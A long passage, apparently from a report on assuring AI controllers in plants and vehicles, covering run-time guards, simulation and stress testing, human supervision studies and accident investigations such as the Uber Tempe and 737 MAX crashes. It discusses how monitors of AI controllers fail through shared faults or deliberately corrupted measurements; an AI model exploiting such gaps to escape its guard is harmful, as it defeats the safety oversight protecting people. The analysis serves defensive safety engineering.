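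As with the reactor's shutdown, even rare shared faults largely determine how often harm occurs. If 1 in 100 of the AI's unsafe proposals comes from a fault that also stops the guard from detecting the danger, harm occurs about once in 99,000 hours instead of once in 10 million. To meet the target, shared faults must cause fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the unsafe proposals, even if nothing else goes wrong with the guard. A second gauge of a different type would help, as long as the same dirt or power failure can't disable both.

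An attacker can create a shared fault deliberately. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines when a guard can still evaluate its switching condition if someone has corrupted the measurements. It also cites work by Kaczmarek that treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor. That work measures how often the monitor misses dangers and raises false alarms, and uses those rates to limit the risk over a stated period. This seems the right way to obtain the guard's failure figure, but only if the measurements include cases where the AI and the monitor receive the same bad data.

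But separate sensors aren't always better. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) suggest giving the monitor its own channel to detect conditions known to degrade the AI, such as poor visibility. They also report that advocates of a rival design would rather have the monitor and the main system use the same inputs, because they expect the main system to have better sensors and perception. This objection matters little for the tank, because a second level gauge is cheap, but a crude independent sensor on a car might miss a pedestrian whom the main cameras saw.

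### Tests on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues built a Simplex guard for a small wheeled robot of the kind that might deliver parcels. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The guard had two simple path-following controllers as backups, and Jäger and colleagues computed in advance the states from which each could recover.

They first ran four sets of 1,000 simulations in which the robot moved exactly as their equations predicted. In each run, they reversed the main controller's steering for up to three seconds. The monitor looked only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres.

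The same look-ahead failed badly on the real robot. The researchers injected 5 to 10 faults per configuration on circular paths of three curvatures. The totals below combine all the circles and backup settings.

| Look-ahead | Times the guard took over | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
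| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip, so the proof behind the simulations didn't apply to the robot. A longer look-ahead made up for this, but the researchers had to find the right length by experiment. All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred when the guard could use both backups, even though each backup had stayed within the limit on its own. The guard's success at 0.75 seconds is also limited evidence, because if all 70 interventions count as independent demands, the 3/n rule shows only that the guard fails less than about 4 times in 100.

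The guard also intervened when it did not need to. In the simulations it took over, on average, when the robot was only about 0.4 metres from its path. Some of that caution was justified, because in some runs the robot went on to drift almost the full metre allowed, but in many others the main controller could safely have stayed in control for longer. On the real robot's gentlest circle, with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the guard intervened 25 to 28 times in each configuration, for at most 10 faults. Some of the extra interventions may have been repeats during a single fault, and others may have been false alarms. The researchers identified one clear false alarm on another circle, when the navigation software redrew the path and the guard miscalculated its curvature for a single control step.

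Averaging the curvature over more of the path could reduce false alarms, but the guard might then miss a sharp bend. The guard also supervised a learned controller, trained to imitate example driving, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. Outside the first and last blocks of the test, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres, and the guard held control for at most about a second.

Other recent work suggests that better design can reduce the drawbacks of filtering. An ordinary barrier filter accepts any command that is safe now, even if it will force a large correction later. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026), a filter that learned to anticipate those corrections cut the average intervention cost by about half across 100 starting conditions in one collision-avoidance task. In simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters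 for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a learned controller broke a limit in 23 percent of time steps without a filter, but broke none with the filter and scored just as well on the task.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learned controller's long-run performance stays optimal under a safety filter if the filter is permissive enough. That condition is hard to meet on real machines, because engineers can permit only what they can show to be safe.

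False alarms can also lead people to switch off the guard. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from this that an automatic recovery was acceptable only if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

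### What still has to be proved about the AI

Advocates sometimes present run-time assurance as a way to deploy an AI without proving anything about it. This claim has some mathematical support. If the model of the machine is correct and the guard works as designed, the guarantee holds for any controller, including a malicious one. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers needn't repeat the verification when the main controller changes, which would be useful to a company that retrains its model every month. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The AI can propose any action, but it controls the machine only while the guard permits it, and the backup doesn't need to match the AI's abilities.

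But the mathematical guarantee assumes a guard that never fails. If the guard fails once in 10,000 times, the AI's rate of unsafe proposals matters as much as the guard's failure rate. If retraining raises the rate of unsafe proposals from one every 1,000 hours to one every 10 hours, harm becomes a hundred times more frequent, even though the guard hasn't changed. The company therefore needs evidence about each new version of the AI, although far less than it would need without a guard. Hobbs and colleagues themselves say that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

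Aviation practice also makes demands on the AI. Engineers rate how rigorously they must develop each function on a scale of development assurance levels, from A for the most critical to E. Fenn and colleagues explain that if the guard has to meet level A, current processes require three things:

- the AI itself meets at least level C;
- the guard correctly detects every failure condition of the AI, in all operating conditions;
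- no failure of the AI can disable the monitor.

They think engineers could meet the last condition by isolating the monitor from the AI, but are unsure whether anyone can meet the other two for a learned component.

A guard is most effective on a machine that can be stopped safely and whose danger an instrument can measure directly. The tank meets both conditions, since closing the inlet is harmless and a gauge measures the danger. The reactor comes close, although stopping the feed doesn't immediately stop a reaction already under way. In such cases, a company could reasonably accept an AI while knowing little more about it than roughly how often it proposes unsafe actions.

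An aircraft in flight can't stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe backups that send a fixed-wing aircraft into a safe circle, but the aircraft eventually runs out of fuel. Auto GCAS only has to keep an F-16 from hitting the ground for a few seconds before the pilot takes over again. Without a pilot, the backup would have to find a runway and land, and would no longer be simple. A power grid is an even harder case, because cutting off supply may protect the equipment but also causes the blackout operators want to avoid.

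### Guards that need learned perception

The other difficult case is a danger that no simple instrument can measure. A car's guard can calculate braking distances perfectly and still let the car hit a pedestrian whom its perception system has missed. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft landing near ground vehicles. The monitor has only the vehicles' apparent positions, so even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk.

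Fenn and colleagues note that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are built with machine learning. A monitor that detects when the AI has left its operating domain also needs a complete definition of that domain, which is difficult to write for a camera on a street. They warn that if the guard's decisions also need machine learning, the guard may be at least as hard to assure as the AI it supervises. If a second guard were added to check the first, the second would then have to be assured.

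In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for learned components. Their dependability approach therefore trusts the AI as little as possible and guards against its failures with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured. But they accept that many of these guards need AI to perceive their surroundings, so most real systems will have to combine this approach with the alternative, which is to make the AI itself trustworthy.

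Where a guard does need learned perception, they suggest limiting trust in it, for example by combining different kinds of perception or dividing the operating domain into small, well-defined parts. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they had already proposed that each step of a safety argument should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the evidence is. For a car with a guard, a deductive argument would have to include how often the AI and the guard miss the same pedestrian, and the company would need evidence for that figure.

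## What simulation, plant trials and supervision experiments show

A company has to know roughly how often its learned controller proposes something unsafe, even with a guard in place, but a new controller has no operating record. Companies therefore usually move to live control in steps, each exposing the plant a little more. For the reactor, the steps would look like this.

| Step | What it adds | What can still go unnoticed |
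|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Thousands of batches, including dangerous ones, at no risk | Anything the model of the plant leaves out |
| Real controller, simulated plant | Delays, lost signals, rounding and wrong units | The same gaps in the model |
| Shadow running | Real sensor readings | How the plant would respond to the AI's commands |
| Supervised live control | The plant's actual response | Failures that the supervisor heads off |
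| Unsupervised control | How the plant copes without the operator | Failures too rare for the length of the record |

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real controller to a simulated plant, so they can measure how the electronics behave instead of assuming it. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a learned controller that regulates the current and position of the hot plasma in an experimental fusion device. Before connecting the controller to the device, the researchers tested it in a simulation with noisy sensors and an assumed feedback delay of 2 milliseconds. It stayed within safe limits, with moderate vertical oscillations. A hardware-in-the-loop test would measure the real delay.

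In shadow running, the AI receives live readings and computes commands, but the old controller keeps running the plant. This can make small errors look harmless. Suppose the reactor is 0.4 degrees too hot, and without cooling this excess would grow by half every minute. The old controller applies enough cooling to remove 0.4 degrees in the next minute, while the AI would have removed only 0.16. The difference is about 2 percent of the full cooling capacity, and an engineer reading the log might well dismiss it. But if the AI always commands 40 percent of the old controller's cooling, then under its control the excess grows by 10 percent a minute. It passes 20 degrees, the point of no return in the earlier model, after 42 minutes. The log would not show this rise, because the old controller kept correcting the temperature.

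Supervised live control reveals such a drift, but if an operator stops the AI as the temperature climbs, nobody learns whether the AI would have recovered by itself. The controller therefore looks worse than it is if every intervention counts as a failure, and better than it is if none does.

### Searching a simulator for rare failures

Ordinary random simulation produces mostly uneventful batches. For example, if the reactor's cooling pump failed in 1 batch in 10,000, and the learned controller then lost control of the temperature 1 time in 20, a million simulated batches would contain only about five runaways.

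Importance sampling makes the rare event common and corrects for it afterwards. The engineer makes the pump fail in half of the simulated batches, then multiplies each resulting runaway by the ratio of the pump failure's real probability to its simulated one:

0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002.

If 2,000 batches produce 50 runaways, the estimate is

50 × 0.0002 ÷ 2,000 = 0.000005,

the same 5 in a million, from a five-hundredth of the work. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) describes the general method, in which testers draw scenarios from a distribution q that favours failures and weight each result by p ÷ q, where p is the distribution they actually care about.

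But the engineer has to know which events to make common in the simulation. If runaways also happen when the stirrer jams, and the simulation doesn't include jams, the estimate leaves out those runaways.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to search for dangerous events in a simulator. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the program chooses the disturbances at each time step, such as sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvre, and earns points for reaching a failure. If a run ends safely, the program loses points according to how far the run was from failing, as *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains. The logarithm of each disturbance's probability is also added to the score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure scores highest. A runaway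 that needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05 (0.0005 together) scores higher than one that needs a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Likelihood matters because a search that ignores it tends to find useless failures. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into an automated car at the last moment, and no software could prevent that crash.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes the drone version discussed earlier. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for near mid-air collisions, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. They also ran two simulators in parallel to look for encounters in which the new system failed and its predecessor, TCAS,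 did not, and reported the results to the developers. A company that retrains its controller could use the same comparison to look for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

This kind of search finds failures for engineers to fix but doesn't estimate the failure rate. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such searches generally can't prove that no failures exist, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) says they usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

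### Why the estimate inherits the simulator's errors

The estimate of 5 in a million is correct for the simulated reactor. Suppose real pumps fail in 1 batch in 1,000, and real cooling water responds more slowly than the model assumes, so that the controller fails in a quarter of those cases. The true rate is then

0.001 × 0.25 = 0.00025,

or 250 in a million, which is 50 times the estimate. Running another two million batches would only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong number. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of the problem in driving, makes the same distinction between sampling uncertainty, which repetition reduces, and systematic modelling errors, which it doesn't.

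Testing on several simulated plants helps somewhat. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a controller trained on a reconstruction of one run of the fusion device and tested, without retuning, on reconstructions of four runs, including the original. It corrected the initial error within 10 to 19 milliseconds each time. This is decent evidence that the controller hadn't just memorised one run, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle any effect that all four reconstructions omit.

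A company can also test the simulator itself against reality. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives an example in which a simulator must match the real rate of near-misses on the road to within 0.02, with 95 percent confidence. The first version produces 45 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios and fails because it reaches only 83 percent confidence. An improved version produces 58 near-misses, and a longer run then puts its rate at 2.83 percent.

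Near-misses are common enough for this to work. A tolerance of 0.02 would be useless for a runaway with a probability of 5 in a million, and a tighter comparison would require measuring the real runaway rate, which the company was using the simulator to avoid. A more modest use of the simulator is to choose which real tests to run. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) does this and uses the real results to correct the simulator's predictions about where other failures lie.

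### A measured gap in a heating network

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares the same learned controller in simulation and on the real high-temperature heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has a gas boiler, two units that generate both heat and electricity, and heat storage. The controller learned by trial and error in a simulator and issued a command every three minutes. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the old rule-based controller automatically took over until the temperature returned to that range.

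The engineers calibrated the simulator with measurements from the plant, and over a two-day check its totals were within 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas. The table compares the learned controller with the rule-based one.

| Measure | Simulated, rules | Simulated, learned | Real, rules | Real, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 90 days | 90 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
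| Shortfall from target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |

The learned controller beat rule-based control on all three measures in simulation but lost on all three on the real network, where the temperature shortfall was nearly four times the simulated value. A simulator can therefore predict totals accurately and still get excursions wrong, which matter more for safety.

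The old rule-based controller's shortfall was 1.1 °C in both settings, so the simulator predicted its performance well but the AI's poorly. One plausible reason is that the AI had trained in the simulator and learned behaviour that worked well there. It kept the storage permanently active and often switched between charging and discharging, which the rule-based controller didn't do. A simulator validated on one pattern of operation may not be valid for another, and learned controllers tend to find new patterns.

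The trial lasted only three days, and the real runs began at different temperatures, so some of the gap may be chance. Lademann and colleagues also describe their factory as a testbed and expect further difficulties in a production plant. Still, the reversal is a reason to doubt failure rates taken from a simulator, because failures depend on the unusual states where models are usually weakest.

### Thirty-five days on a distillation column

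The best-documented live trial in a chemical plant took place in Yokkaichi, Japan, in a unit then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to adjust two valves by hand because conventional control couldn't handle sudden changes in the weather.

Yokogawa and JSR spent a year and a half on the project. According to Yokogawa (2022), the AI first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked its behaviour against past records, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes an intermediate step in which operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system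 themselves. This step is a useful addition to the usual sequence of tests because the plant responds to the AI's choices, unlike in shadow running, but a person still sees each command before it takes effect.

In an 840-hour trial from 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI moved the valves directly. The plant's existing interlocks stayed in place, and the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Virtually nobody needed to intervene, and the products met their specifications.

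The trial was a success, but it is weak evidence of safety. Even if no dangerous event occurred, the 3/t rule gives an upper limit of about 31 dangerous events a year. That limit is about 300 times the rate of 0.1 a year that companies may assume for an ordinary control system. The trial also had no simultaneous comparison, and the 40 percent saving in steam that the companies later reported is relative to earlier manual control.

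The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI ran stably for almost a year with no observed problems, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. A year without a dangerous event lowers the upper limit on the rate of such events to about 3 a year.

It isn't clear that all this experience comes from one controller. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same AI model could remain in use after modifications to the plant. But according to the company's later account, a new, more stable version took over in April 2022. The two are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different shutdowns. If the model did change, the original 35 days are evidence about a version the plant no longer runs.

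The AI is still in use, and one of the plant's staff puts its reliability at 100 percent. He probably means that it keeps the liquid level within 5 percent of its target, and in that sense he may be right. A safety engineer would rather know how often the interlocks or the shutdown system had to act, but neither the 2022 nor the 2023 announcement gives that number. Publishing it would take little effort and make the trial far more informative.

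Later deployments have been larger but no better documented on this point. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, Yokogawa introduced its agents in three phases, one section of the unit at a time. Initial results showed 10 to 15 percent less use of steam and of amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5 percent less electricity. CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* reports about 80 percent fewer manual interventions at a Japanese cement plant that combines predictive control with AI. Fewer interventions could mean that the process is steadier or that operators have stopped checking, and the figure alone doesn't show which. AI control is also becoming an ordinary product. Yokogawa (2026) announced a version of its main plant control system that supports AI control, with sales from 19 November 2026.

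### Whether a supervisor can fill the gap

Since no trial of this length can show that a controller is safe, companies rely on a person to monitor it, and official guidance often recommends this. The staged plan for the reactor depends on an operator catching nine in ten of the controller's errors.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of an operator's job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they understand, then leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without practice, so operators are poorly prepared for the difficult situations left to them. Bainbridge also cited vigilance research in which even motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened.

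She also observed that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm on an automated reactor may have a few minutes to do the same. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is wrong. The Yokkaichi trial showed a mild form of this problem. During the 35 days, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, which is good for morale but makes a future error easier to miss.

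Experiments support much of her argument. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 82 percent of these when the system's reliability varied over time, but only about 33 percent when it stayed constant. They did very well when monitoring was their only task, so the problem lay in how they divided their attention.

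To see what this could mean for the reactor, suppose the controller causes one demand a year and the shutdown fails 2 times in 1,000. With an operator who misses 1 error in 10, the vessel ruptures at exactly the tolerable rate. With one who misses 67 in 100, the rate is

1 × 0.67 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.0000134 a year,

nearly seven times too high.

That is probably too pessimistic for a reactor with an independent alarm, because nothing prompted the volunteers to look. It is a better guide to errors that an operator has to notice without help. However, the automation in the experiment failed several times in a session, and a supervisor has much more reason to relax when a controller fails only once a year.

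People also rely on automation when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in another simulated flight task. Some students had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention, and others had only the gauges. When the computer failed to prompt them, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When it gave wrong advice, about 65 percent followed it, although working gauges showed that the advice was wrong.

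Most research on taking over control comes from driving. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. They took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and less time if the situation was urgent. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, drivers with no emergency to deal with took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. A system that allows ten seconds would therefore give most drivers enough time, but not all. After taking the wheel, the driver still has to understand the situation and respond correctly.

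How quickly drivers get their hands back on the wheel is a poor guide to control rooms, where an operator may have several minutes but must work out what a chemical process has been doing. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a more relevant review by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, combined 18 experiments. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but made people worse at coping when it failed. This decline was greatest once the automation went beyond helping people understand a situation and began to choose or carry out the response. Plants make the same change when they move from automation that advises operators to automation that controls the process directly.

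Adding a person doesn't always improve on the AI, even in ordinary decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the experiments involved tasks such as classifying images or making forecasts, so the result applies only loosely to plants. But it suggests that a supervisor will be least useful when the controller outperforms people, and those are the controllers companies most want to install.

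Supervision is still useful, and alarms that don't depend on the AI, regular practice in manual control and simulated failures should all improve it. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. An operator whose reactor causes one demand every ten years might see four in a career. A company that wants to claim this operator responds correctly nine times in ten should test the claim on the plant's own simulator, with failures the operator doesn't expect.

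### Tools that only advise

Some suppliers have kept their AI at the advisory stage. Honeywell released its Experion Operations Assistant in April 2026, after pilots with the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that the assistant predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would normally have occurred, which gave operators time to correct the problem. Emerson (2026) announced similar tools that analyse alarms and recommend actions in power and water plants, while operators keep command.

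Extra minutes help operators work out what a process is doing. But the figures are Honeywell's own, and an average lead time leaves out false warnings and alarms the assistant failed to predict. Skitka's experiment with students shows why missed predictions matter, since operators used to early warnings may look less carefully when none appears. The pilots tested only prediction, with a person choosing the response, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the software could choose and carry out a safe response by itself.

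Some suppliers are also cautious about autonomous AI. Rob McGreevy, chief product officer of the industrial software company AVEVA, says in MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which AVEVA sponsored, that autonomous AI still needs much more testing and validation. He expects AI to work mostly as an adviser for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, repetitive tasks. Timo Lindfors of the IT supplier Advania told the Finnish electronics publication ETN that he knew of no site in Finland where AI changes the networks connecting industrial equipment without human approval. He expects companies to begin with tasks whose consequences they can contain, and to loosen the limits as those tasks succeed. He also wants the AI to present a plan for undoing each change before making it, which is sensible for network settings but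 wouldn't work for a runaway reaction, because an operator can't undo one.

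## What accident and attack investigations show

Trials and operating records mostly describe systems that worked, whereas accident investigators study a failure and can often trace it to a false assumption that people relied on before deployment. In most of the cases below, a test could have exposed that assumption beforehand.

### Three seconds to respond

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it unstable in some rare conditions. Albright (2019), a pilot who studied the first crash, explains that Boeing wanted to avoid a new type certification and extra pilot training, so it relied on an automatic function called MCAS. MCAS, which used no machine learning, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings met the air at too steep an angle.

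In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Maintenance staff had miscalibrated a sensor, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to its false readings. MCAS also acted on a false reading in the Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people in March 2019.

Boeing had classified a malfunction of MCAS as "Major", assuming that pilots would deal with it. Engineers normally have to show that a Major failure happens less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in a billion for a catastrophic one. The assumption about pilots was false, and it made the requirement 10,000 times less strict.

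AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators. Boeing had followed US Federal Aviation Administration guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer and faced events they "did not understand or know how to resolve". According to DW, the investigators found Boeing's assumptions wrong even though they were consistent with industry guidelines, so a company can follow accepted guidance and still use a wrong number in its safety calculation.

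Boeing could have exposed the error in a flight simulator by testing ordinary crews, without warning, with a false sensor reading that triggered every associated alarm and made MCAS activate again after each correction. Boeing had not examined repeated erroneous activations. The investigators also criticised MCAS's reliance on one sensor. The aircraft carried two, and comparing their readings would have revealed the fault.

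The design was one of several causes. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors. They also thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after faults on earlier flights.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving the modified Volvo at about 45 miles an hour, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software did and published the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

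| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
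| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |

Uber's designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each change made the woman appear to stand still.

At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and still had enough room to stop. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from its recorded speed. If the software had correctly predicted her path even then, it would have prevented the collision.

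Uber built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system similarly feared needless pull-ups, but their system still acts by itself at the last moment. Uber relied on the employee to act at that point and gave her no alert when the delay began. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software was not designed to brake hard to make the crash less severe.

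Volvo's emergency braking could have served as a guard, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

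Safety in an emergency therefore depended on the operator paying attention. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

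In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to that ranking. He thinks a loss of vigilance is inevitable after 72 routine trips around the route, and that safety agencies blame drivers too readily. The experiments on supervisors support his view. If most people would eventually stop watching, replacing this driver would not have removed the danger.

Uber already had a camera pointed at the operator, so it could have reviewed recordings from ordinary trips to see how often operators looked away. A test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed road could have exposed the fault in the car's predictions.

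Uber's mileage could not show that its self-driving cars were safe. The fleet had driven an 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Even if there had been no deaths, the 3/t rule would show only that the death rate was below one per 187,000 miles, a limit nearly 500 times the average American rate.

### Moving after a collision

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and, according to NBC Bay Area, did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

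The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to review the crash, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, to which it was programmed to respond by leaving the traffic lane. Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a lane may cause another crash, but it was wrong to assume that it was also safe after this collision. The definition of a safety function requires a safe state to relate to a specific hazardous event, and with a person under the car, the safe state was to stay still.

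Tests that end at the moment of impact can't expose this kind of fault. Testers would need to place a dummy under or beside the car and see what the car does next.

A related fault appeared 19 months later at Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes how an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox taxi and fell next to it. The taxi then started to move but didn't touch the rider. Zoox found that a nearly stationary car could lose track of someone lying beside it, and updated the software in all 270 vehicles.

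### Faulty predictions in 2025

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a software release broadly deployed in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

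Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, about a week after the broad deployment. The company knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions. The older feature caused this behaviour only after the prediction method changed, so checking the new method on its own might have missed the problem. Comparing the old and new releases on replayed school-bus encounters would have been more likely to catch it.

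The violations continued after the repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but the sequence differs from the one in Waymo's filing because the car stopped and then acted on a person's wrong answer.

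Prediction also failed at Zoox. On 8 April 2025, one of its empty taxis collided with a car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox says that when another vehicle creeps out of a driveway and then stops, a taxi travelling above 40 miles an hour might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle will keep going, and plan its path accordingly. The false assumption was that the prediction was reliable enough to plan around. Simulating hesitant drivers at higher speeds could have exposed it, and Zoox used simulation to confirm the speed threshold for the problem within two days.

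Companies often use learned models to predict what other drivers will do, but neither filing identifies the faulty predictor as a learned model. The filings officially document faulty prediction software, but they are weaker evidence about machine learning.

### An attack on the safety system

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI, they used malware called TRITON, which targeted the plant's safety instrumented system, in June and again in August. The US government attributes the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

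The security firm FireEye reported in 2017 that some of the controllers went into a fail-safe state and shut down the process, which prompted the owner to investigate. If the controllers had kept running, the plant might have had no warning, and the damage could have stayed hidden, like a stuck shutdown valve.

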